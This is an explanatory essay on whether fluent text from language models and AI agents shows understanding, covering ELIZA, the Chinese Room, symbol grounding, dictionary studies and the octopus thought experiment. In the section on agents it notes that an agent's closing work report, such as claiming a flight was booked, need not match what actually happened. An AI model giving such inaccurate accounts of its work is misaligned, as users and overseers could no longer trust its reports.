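# Fluent Language as Evidence of Understanding in Language Models and AI Agents

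## Language models, understanding and grounding: what the question is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do AI agents, which do tasks such as writing software or handling customer requests with little supervision. Their prose is fluent, meaning that it is grammatical, coherent and well organised, whether or not it is true. When a person explains a subject fluently, listeners usually take this as a sign that the person understands it. It is much less clear that fluency is a sign of understanding in a machine.

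Inferring understanding from fluent language has practical consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, warns that users trust incorrect outputs because the wording is fluent and confident. For judging such outputs, understanding means grasping the meaning of words or a situation well enough to use that grasp in new cases. Some authors also require more, such as intention or experience.

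### How developers make a language model

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model gives most of the probability to "Paris". Software generates a whole essay by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and running the function again.

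The model acquires this skill in pretraining. Developers gather huge amounts of text from books, encyclopedias and the web. The training software holds back a token, the model predicts it, and the software compares the prediction with what the human author wrote. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the right token slightly more probable next time. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), prediction improves in an almost law-like way as developers add parameters, text and computing power.

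This procedure never compares a sentence with the world. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that the objective is a plausible continuation, so they find it unsurprising that models produce plausible falsehoods, often called hallucinations. But the true continuation is very often also the most probable one. Text on the web records who first walked on the moon and what lemons taste like, so a model that predicts such text well picks up a good deal of information about the world.

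People who want to settle quickly whether language models understand tend to say that a model "just" predicts the next token. Shanahan once wrote that a bare model does not really know anything, because all it does is sequence prediction, and readers took him to be explaining the whole system away. He now rejects that reading, and says that "cast as" would have been the better phrase in a similar sentence about "reducing" intelligent tasks to next-token prediction. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that "next token predictor" is too low-level a description of a model, much as most people find "number cruncher" too low-level given what its makers train it to do. This seems right as far as it goes, since we know from the training objective what the model had to get good at, but not what it had to learn in order to do so.

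Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a forum argument or a legal contract. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer. Developers use a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where correctness can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

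The facts in a model's answer and the tone of that answer have partly separate origins, which affects how the tone should be read. An explainer from the technology publisher O'Reilly traces a wrong answer about history chiefly to the pretraining data, but a condescending manner or a needless refusal to post-training. Post-training can also teach a model to express uncertainty. In a person, hesitation often comes from the gap in memory that it signals. A model may also hesitate in the right places, but developers have to bring this about, and a preference for answers that sound helpful will not necessarily do so.

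An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a database. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model predicts its next step. This loop may run hundreds of times. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. The transcript is the complete record of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The outcome, or environment state, is what is true in the files or database at the end. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists. The model generates this work report token by token, like everything else it writes. Earlier tool results influence the report because they are part of the input, but nothing in the process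 guarantees that the report matches them.

### ELIZA

People credited machines with understanding long before language models existed. In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum described a conversation program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", keep the words between them and reply "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb the same way. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty keywords.

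Weizenbaum's best-known ELIZA script imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum observed that the patient supplies the background knowledge and insight in such an exchange. He reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and an IEEE Spectrum article about the program is titled *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

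Weizenbaum called the impression that ELIZA understood its users an "illusion of understanding." He argued that keeping a conversation going is weak evidence of understanding, and that a stricter test is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input, so it could hardly begin to do this.

Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that the illusion that ELIZA understood people rests on ordinary interpretation, which people do all the time and could not function without. On his account, Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying that process, and it became famous as a chatbot by accident. If Shrager is right, people don't have to be gullible to experience the illusion, and knowing how a program works may protect them less than one would hope.

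### Command of language and the use of it

Mahowald and colleagues describe the mistake more exactly. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. Writing "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" with a plural verb, even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before it, takes formal competence. Inferring from the sentence that one should close the door quietly takes functional competence and draws on knowledge about dogs, sleep and doors.

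Their evidence for the distinction comes from studies of the human brain. In scanning experiments, the brain's language areas respond when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or logic. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, may still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, can keep speaking fluently while they lose knowledge that speech normally relies on, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

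Language models' progress to formal competence is visible in their output. A crude model built from three-word sequences in *Moby Dick* continued "The meaning of life is" with "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences, and its successors produced sentences that also made sense. On BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with faulty ones, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters scored 86%, compared with 89% for people.

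Mahowald and colleagues judged functional competence to be patchy, pointing out that GPT-4 did well on arithmetic with small numbers and badly with large ones. That judgment is now out of date. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Recent progress has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone, according to the same report. This fits what Mahowald and colleagues suspected, that word prediction by itself teaches models the form of language more reliably than its use.

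The warning against two fallacies has lasted. One is to infer good thinking from good language, as ELIZA's users did. The other is to conclude that a model must be a poor model of language because it makes mistakes in reasoning.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to the distinction, arguing that separate mechanisms in the brain do not show that language and thought develop separately, and that language may shape thinking in ways that tests on aphasic patients miss. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for the separation inside language models, whose designers did not build it in. Both papers raise serious questions about mechanism, but weighing the evidence requires only the weaker premise that a system can succeed at the form of language and still fail at its use.

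### Two kinds of grounding

People use "grounding" for two different things. Grounding in the world is a connection between a word or internal state and the thing it is about, one that does not depend on a human interpreter. The philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the lack of this connection central to their doubts about symbol-processing programs. A statement is grounded in evidence when something the system has read, observed or done supports it. Anthropic uses this second sense when it recommends "groundedness checks" for research agents, in which a grader verifies that the retrieved sources support the agent's claims.

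Words can refer to real things without the speaker having evidence for a claim, and the reverse is also possible. A harbour master who has worked with boats for thirty years might announce, without looking, that the ferry left at noon. The word "ferry" undoubtedly refers to ferries here, but the harbour master has no evidence for the statement. A simple program that copies "ferry departed 12:04" from the harbour log has excellent evidence, whether or not it understands the word "ferry". Proving that a model's words refer to real things would therefore not show that the model had checked any particular claim.

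Whether a system is conscious is a further question. A system is conscious if it has experiences, whereas whether it understands an instruction, in the sense used here, depends on what it can do with the instruction in new circumstances. An infant presumably feels pain long before it understands a sentence, and a machine could conceivably follow an argument and feel nothing. Some philosophers hold that real understanding requires experience, but that claim needs an argument.

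### The likelihood ratio

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how much a fluent explanation should change someone's opinion. This ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of students who understand a topic can explain it fluently, and that 10% of those who do not understand it can too. A fluent explanation is then nine times as likely from a student who understands as from one who does not. A teacher who starts at even odds that a student understands should move to nine to one, or 90%, after hearing a fluent explanation. A teacher who starts at 20%, or odds of one to four, should move to nine to four, or about 69%.

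A system trained to be fluent on every topic might fluently explain 99% of the topics it understands and 95% of those it does not. The likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, so a fluent explanation raises the probability that the system understands the topic from 50% to only about 51%. The explanation is almost no evidence of understanding, even if it is better written than any student's.

A ratio near one barely changes an earlier opinion, whether generous or sceptical, so this result is not evidence that the system lacks understanding. Fluency is still very strong evidence of formal competence, since a model without that competence writes like the *Moby Dick* program. Failure can also be informative, though it will be rare, because on the invented figures a garbled explanation is five times as likely if the system does not understand (5% against 1%). Learning more from success requires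 a task on which understanding makes a larger difference to the result, such as Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions.

ELIZA's users can be described in the same way. From a lifetime of talking to people, they had learned roughly how strongly a sensible reply indicates understanding, and they wrongly gave ELIZA's replies the same weight.

### Two readings of a confident tone

Critics often charge that language models sound most authoritative where their claims are least grounded in evidence. Taken literally, this means that models sound more authoritative as the evidence for their claims gets weaker. Another reading is that a model sounds about equally authoritative whether or not evidence supports what it says.

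The likelihood ratio distinguishes evidence against a claim from no evidence either way. Suppose a model sounds confident in 60% of its well-supported answers and 90% of its unsupported ones. The ratio for "this answer is supported" is then two thirds, so a confident tone is a reason to trust the answer less. If both figures are 90%, the ratio is one. Tone then carries no information, and the reader has to check something else, such as the source, the transcript or the database.

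A model that sounds equally confident whether or not its claims are supported is easy to confuse with one that sounds more confident when they are unsupported. If tone stays level while support drops, the gap between confidence and support is widest where support is weakest, and people remember and repeat those cases. Confident fabrications fit both readings equally well, however many are collected. Telling the readings apart requires a comparison with the same model's supported answers, preferably on questions of similar kind and difficulty, to see whether it sounds less confident when it is right.

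## The Chinese Room and the dictionary: symbols without meaning

Weizenbaum's stricter test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. By the late 1970s some programs could do this within narrow limits. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written one that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger when asked, although the story doesn't include that detail. It relied on a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

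In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used Schank's work to argue that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program, however good its answers are. He was arguing against "strong AI", his term for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program also explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

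### Searle's room

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with rules for choosing which characters to pass back. Searle follows the rules by looking only at the shapes of the characters. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and refer to the characters he passes back as answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.

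The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Readers find his Chinese answers as good as his English ones, though he understands the English and none of the Chinese. The example therefore assumes that answers this good are equally likely with or without understanding, which means a likelihood ratio of one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion:

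1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

By understanding, Searle means more than the ability to use words well in new cases. He requires intentionality, the property of beliefs and desires that makes them about something. He thinks the symbols in a computer are about something only to the people who write the program or read its output. He grants that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German. But he says a computer understands nothing at all, and neither does his car or his adding machine.

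Searle says that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. But he denies that running a program could be enough by itself, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

### The systems reply

The most common objection to Searle's argument, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. He corresponds to a computer's central processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese on its own.

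Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Someone might suggest that he contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

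Having the man memorise the rules does not settle whether the system understands, because a process inside a person can do things the person doesn't know about. Suppose someone memorises rules for rearranging rows of noughts and ones without being told that the rows stand for numbers. The procedure may well multiply those numbers, though the person would deny doing any arithmetic. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a human could follow to play chess without knowing the game. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, likewise notes that "the system does not understand" does not follow from "the man does not understand". He thinks the argument survives as a challenge to explain how a system can understand when the part that manipulates its symbols does not.

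Searle makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should believe in the subsystem that understands Chinese. The only evidence for it is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that by the same standard his stomach would understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing. This comparison seems weak because an interpreter would have to invent a code to read a conversation about hamburgers into a stomach, whereas the room's answers make sense in a language that already existed. The systems reply shows that Searle has not proved that the room lacks understanding, but it gives no independent reason to think that the room has any.

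### The robot reply

Other critics agree that the room understands nothing, but they think this is because it is cut off from the world. If engineers put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, the program would control a body that walks about, hammers nails and eats. These critics argue that such a robot would really understand, because its symbols would be connected to things.

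Searle first points out that this reply gives up strong AI, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes to shapes, so he concludes that the robot understands no more than the room did.

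Searle's answer to the robot reply is weaker than his answer to the systems reply. Harnad (2025) explains why in *Language writ large*. A program is the same program whatever runs it, so Searle can take the computer's place completely. But seeing and moving depend on particular physical equipment, and he cannot take the place of a camera or an arm. Inside the robot, he does only part of what the robot does, so his failure to understand is weaker evidence that the whole robot doesn't understand. Searle can still say that nobody learns what a symbol means from a wire connected to a camera. Whether the robot understands would then depend on how its senses and symbols are connected, which Searle's example leaves open.

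Searle also concedes that behaviour can be evidence of intentionality, though he thinks that knowledge of the mechanism can cancel it. If a robot behaved just like a human over a large range of situations, he says, it would be rational to credit it with intentionality until we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

### Programs that learn

People wrote the rules in Schank's program, whereas a language model learns its parameters from text. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) argues that the success of neural networks undermines Searle, who treated abilities such as recognising a face as specifically biological. Networks running on ordinary computers now recognise images very well. This counts against some of Searle's remarks about brains, but not against the Chinese Room, where he assumes from the start that the program performs perfectly.

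A language model is a program, so a person could in principle work out its next token by hand. With one multiplication for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and one second for each multiplication, a single token would take more than five thousand years. Some of Searle's critics hold that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, and it is hard to judge an intuition about what someone would understand after calculating for that long.

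### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) accepted Searle's conclusion about symbol manipulation and asked what else was needed besides the manipulation itself. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine based only on their shapes, and that people can systematically interpret as meaning something.

Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese from it as a second language looks up one string of unknown characters and finds only more unknown characters. This is difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers and decipherers of ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language, and he thinks a purely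 symbolic model of the mind faces the same task.

The symbols in such a system have an interpretation, but Harnad calls it "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. Likewise, the words in a book mean something because readers understand them.

Harnad's proposed solution starts from people's ability to discriminate between things they see and to identify them. To discriminate is to judge how alike two things look, and to identify is to give the same name to everything of a certain kind. For discrimination, Harnad proposes *iconic representations*, internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. These don't help with identification, because horses cast endlessly many shapes on the retina, and the shapes blend into those of donkeys and mules. Identification needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything they might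 be confused with. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these features from examples and corrections.

Once "horse" and "stripes" have such a connection to the world, combination can do the rest:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who has never seen a zebra, but can recognise horses and stripes, could use this description to identify one at first sight. The word "zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad claims only that some words must be connected directly to the senses, and "horse" need not be one of them.

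The proposal assumes that members of a category share features that a learner can find. Many philosophers doubted this, often citing Wittgenstein's remarks on the variety of things we call "games". Harnad replied that nobody had yet looked properly, since learning algorithms were new. The later success of image recognition supports his view for visible things. Abstract words have to get their meaning through definitions, and the proposal depends heavily on how much meaning definitions can convey.

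### How many words need grounding

Harnad and his colleagues later studied this using real dictionaries. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined. They counted only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and left out words like "if" and "the".

Let *V* be the set of all words in the dictionary and *U* the subset that someone already knows. A word is definable from *U* if every word in its definition is either in *U* or definable from *U*. *U* is a *grounding set* if every word in *V* is either in *U* or definable from it.

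An invented dictionary defines "hot" by "warm", "warm" by "hot", "fire" by "hot" and "hearth" by "fire". A reader who knows either "hot" or "warm" can learn the other three words. A reader who knows only "fire" cannot, because "hot" and "warm" are defined only by each other. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that, in general, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every definitional circle. If the reader knows no word in some circle, they can never learn the words in it. If they know at least one word in every circle, some unknown word always has a definition made up of known words, so they can keep learning words until none are left.

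Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) applied this to four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*. They first removed the words that appear in no other word's definition, then the words that appear only in the definitions of those already removed, and so on. The remaining words, which they call the Kernel, made up about 7% to 12% of each dictionary. In the invented example, the Kernel would be "hot" and "warm". They then looked for the smallest grounding set within the Kernel.

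| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | about 1,396 |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries are approximate because finding the smallest set is computationally very hard, and several days of computing produced only nearly optimal answers. In every dictionary, the set is between 1% and 2% of the words analysed. The few hundred words needed for the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are far fewer than the 2,000 their publishers had aimed to use to define everything. Each dictionary has a great many different sets of the smallest size.

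To get these numbers, the researchers simplified a good deal, ignoring word order and using only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) also points out this limitation. The sets are not a list of the words children learn first. Words in the Kernel tend to be more common and learned younger, but the differences are modest. The large, tightly connected group of words that makes up most of the Kernel is on average no more concrete than the words outside it, though one would expect it to be if people learned these words by looking and touching. Harnad himself warns against assuming that a child needs to ground only about a thousand words and can get the rest from definitions.

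The theorem is about definitions, but ordinary text also describes who did what to whom and which events follow which. The fact that a reader cannot learn meanings from circular definitions alone does not show that nobody could learn them from a whole library. In a footnote to his 1990 paper, Harnad says that all of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary, but he gives no separate argument for this. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later defended a similar claim with their own thought experiment.

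### Where Searle and Harnad differ

Searle's argument applies to any program, including one that controls a robot. He allows that a machine with the causal powers of a brain could understand, but he does not know what those powers are. Harnad's problem concerns symbols that have no connection to what they stand for, and he thinks a system that learns categories through its senses could solve it. His test is also behavioural, since the system must discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admits that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning, but says it is as close as we can hope to get.

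He also limited the problem to models of the human mind. If an automated dictionary does its job, its makers don't need its symbols to mean anything to it.

Language models do not fit neatly into Harnad's 1990 scheme. He held that neural networks are not symbol systems and saw them as the link between names and objects. But a model trained only on text is a neural network whose entire input consists of symbols. Philosophers have since restated the grounding problem for such networks.

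### Harnad on ChatGPT

*Language writ large* is an edited conversation between Harnad and GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Harnad thinks that ChatGPT does not understand, and that we do not know how it can do so much without understanding. He thinks that its words have no connection to the things they refer to, and that it does not feel like anything to be ChatGPT when it processes a sentence.

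He distinguishes between learning a category through direct experience and learning it through words. A castaway on an island of edible and poisonous mushrooms has to learn to tell them apart by trial and error, unless somebody who knows the difference describes it. The description helps only if the castaway already knows what its words refer to. But the source of the description does not need to know, so a textbook or ChatGPT can also teach people about mushrooms. On this account, the reader supplies the grounding, much as ELIZA's users supplied the background knowledge, but ChatGPT's text often contains information new to the reader.

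This explains how ungrounded text can be useful, but not how a model produces such good text. Harnad lists nine hunches about what might help. One is that very large numbers of sentences may together have a pattern that resembles the world, even though single words do not resemble things. Another comes from studies of perception. People see two shades on either side of the boundary between blue and green as more different than two equally distant shades of green. Similarly, when neural networks learn categories, their internal representations of members of the same category move closer together, and those of different categories move apart. A third draws on Noam Chomsky's conjecture that some rules of grammar are limits on what people can think. If so, text written by people would reflect those limits, and a model could learn them.

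Harnad believes that such regularities constrain what a model writes without connecting its words to things, but he reports no experiments on them. The first hunch also brings him closer to his opponents than he seems to acknowledge, because if the pattern of sentences resembles the pattern of facts, a model that has learned the pattern of sentences has also learned something about the pattern of facts.

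During the conversation, Harnad tells GPT-4 that he knows when it is getting lost because it keeps using words like "complex", "abstract" and "relationships". If that were generally true, a model's style would give readers some warning of weak content. But this is one expert's impression from one conversation, and Harnad knew the subject well enough to notice the weak content anyway.

Harnad gave a talk on these ideas at the research institute of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who disagreed with him. Bengio said that the models have another kind of understanding, and that developers were already extending the same methods to input from sensors. Harnad replies that grounding has to be built from the bottom up, and that attaching cameras and arms to a finished language model would connect it at best to a toy world. He compares the combination to a robot that looks things up in an encyclopedia,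 where any grounding belongs to the robot. It is not obvious why the order should matter so much, since a system that began with text would pass the behavioural test Harnad proposed in 1990 if it ended up able to discriminate, identify and describe things as well as people do.

### Which problem to solve

Müller thinks that people who argue about grounding are often working on different problems. He separates a hard problem from an easy one, following the philosopher David Chalmers's division of the problems of consciousness. The hard problem is how anything physical gives rise to meaning. Müller counts the experience of understanding as part of understanding, so solving this problem would require solving the problem of consciousness too. The easy problem, which is the only one he considers urgent, is how to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do.

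In 2008 the roboticist Luc Steels announced that the grounding problem was solved, citing robots with bodies and sensors that developed ways of communicating about the objects around them. Müller objects that this does not answer Searle, because the programmers decided what counted as successful communication, and because simulating a process does not produce its result, just as a model of lactation produces no milk. He does, however, count Steels's work among the answers we already have to the easy problem. He also argues that meaning requires goals, because without them there is no difference between using a symbol rightly and using it wrongly.

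The easy problem is the more useful one for judging what a language model's prose is evidence of. Experiments can show what a model can do with a word in situations it has not encountered before. They cannot answer Searle's question, because he stipulated that the room would answer everything correctly.

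## The octopus test: can meaning be learned from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's point about the dictionary to language models. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. At the time, researchers were writing that models such as GPT-2 and Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" text, and Bender and Koller thought these words misled the public.

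### Form, intent and meaning

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a text file or the movements of a speaker's tongue. People produce form for a purpose, perhaps to inform someone, to ask for something or just to be sociable. Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. If *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents, they define meaning as a relation between the two:

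*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*M* is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

The same expression can be paired with many intents. "It's cold in here" may be a complaint about the heating or a request to close the window. Its conventional meaning, roughly that the temperature in this place is low, is the same in both uses. Bender and Koller define conventional meaning as a relation *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, where *S* is the set of standing meanings that a language gives its expressions. A listener who knows English recovers the standing meaning from the sentence, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out the intent.

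Both relations connect language to something outside it. The intent behind "Open the window!" is about a window, and a standing meaning must be something one can check against a world, even if that world is only a set of bank accounts. But a model's training text contains expressions without the intents or standing meanings that go with them. Bender and Koller conclude that the model can learn neither *M* nor *C*, however much text it is trained on.

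The argument depends heavily on how it defines meaning. If meaning is a relation and text contains only one side of it, the conclusion needs just one more premise, that the expressions in the text cannot reveal the other side. This premise is not obvious, since scientists often infer hidden causes from their visible effects. Bender and Koller use thought experiments to make it plausible.

### The octopus

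Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Bender and Koller ask whether A will notice.

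At first A wants small talk, which the octopus can probably provide. A and B have spent many evenings exchanging trivial news. Such messages are mostly social, so they need to be coherent but don't have to match anything on the islands. This stage is meant to show that a system can hold a pleasant conversation without knowing what any of its words mean.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks how it could be improved. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build one. But it may have noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B often answered messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!" If the octopus sends the same reply, A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A alone gives the reply its meaning.

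Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus would fail to help, because useful advice would require connecting the words with actual sticks and bears, as well as some reasoning and invention.

Unlike Searle, who assumed perfect answers, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also reads them as claiming that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus.

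The catapult stage is the most relevant to what fluent prose is evidence of. A assumes that B wrote the reply and that people who write English mean something by it, so she supplies both the standing meaning and the intent, much as ELIZA's users did. "Cool idea, great job!" would suit almost any message about almost any invention, so the octopus is nearly as likely to send it as someone who has followed the instructions, and the likelihood ratio is close to one. A warning that the arm is too short to clear the frame would be much stronger evidence of understanding, because it would suit very few messages besides hers.

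### Code without its results

The bear emergency tests reasoning and invention along with meaning, so Bender and Koller add a narrower example. They treat a Java program's meaning as the function that turns its inputs into outputs. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to execute a program. During training, the model sees only the code, with no sample inputs or outputs, and never sees a program run. In a companion example, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

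Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous and unfair. They argue that the tasks are impossible because nothing in the training data links the form to what it is about.

Real code does contain such links in the form of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a function gives the right result. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Julian Michael disagrees in his 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus*. Suppose a file defines a function that squares a number, and a later test begins "assertEquals(square(7),". To predict the next token well, a model has to come up with 49. Working out what the function does is then part of predicting text, and nobody has to tell the model that unit tests are special.

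Michael admits that programmers choose which cases to test, so a model might learn their habits instead of the rules of Java. This is a reason to expect mistakes on unusual programs, but it doesn't imply that nothing can be learned. Other text contains similar evidence about the world. For example, people paste a program's output into forum posts, and newspapers print football scores beside league tables that have to agree with them.

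Michael also extends the octopus story. Suppose the octopus has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words mean. It then swims ashore, and A shows it examples of light, dark, warm and the other extremes. The octopus can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word partly from the messages and partly from the examples. Bender accepted in an online discussion that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could learn a lot from the patterns in text.

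The original thesis therefore holds only in a narrower form than its wording suggests. Text alone will not enable the octopus to pick out a coconut on the beach, but the octopus may learn most of what it needs for that from text, much as a reader who already knows a small grounding set of words can learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions.

### The bear prompt after GPT-2

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the octopus's problem. When they asked how someone with only some sticks should deal with a bear, its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the question into a story in which a survivalist gives advice. One continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another included the hashtag #YouCanDoIt. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and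 the other gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that such problems were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

Their claim about arithmetic soon turned out to be wrong. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, which was then still a pure language model, and it got the sums right. According to Michael, it also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear after careful rewording of the prompt. Without such rewording, today's chatbots tell the user not to run, to back away slowly and to look as large as possible, and they can suggest how to use the sticks. Bender and Koller described the octopus's task as a weak form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written messages. A later study is titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025).

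Even so, good advice about bears doesn't refute the argument. Such advice is common on the web, so a model may be recalling it, whereas the octopus was meant to face something new. Bender and Koller also exempt systems whose training includes information beyond form, which puts today's chatbots outside their argument as stated. Photographs would count as such information, and human ratings and automatic checks on whether code works arguably would too. Because of this exemption, the success of chatbots doesn't refute the argument, but the argument also can't show that chatbots understand nothing.

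GPT-2's failure was not strong evidence either, because a model can have an ability that a given prompt doesn't bring out. Michael points out that developers had trained GPT-2 to continue web pages, not to give advice, and bad advice may be a likely continuation.

It is hard to say what evidence could count against Bender and Koller's thesis. They claim that some test would expose a system trained only on form, and no number of passed tests can prove that there isn't one. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott calls their position "axiomatic rejection" and contrasts it with the "duck test", on which a model that behaves as if it understands does understand. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions that were supposed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the people behind the challenge,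 what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. She was right, since researchers later found that shortcuts made the questions easier than intended, but someone who always answers this way can't learn anything from a test.

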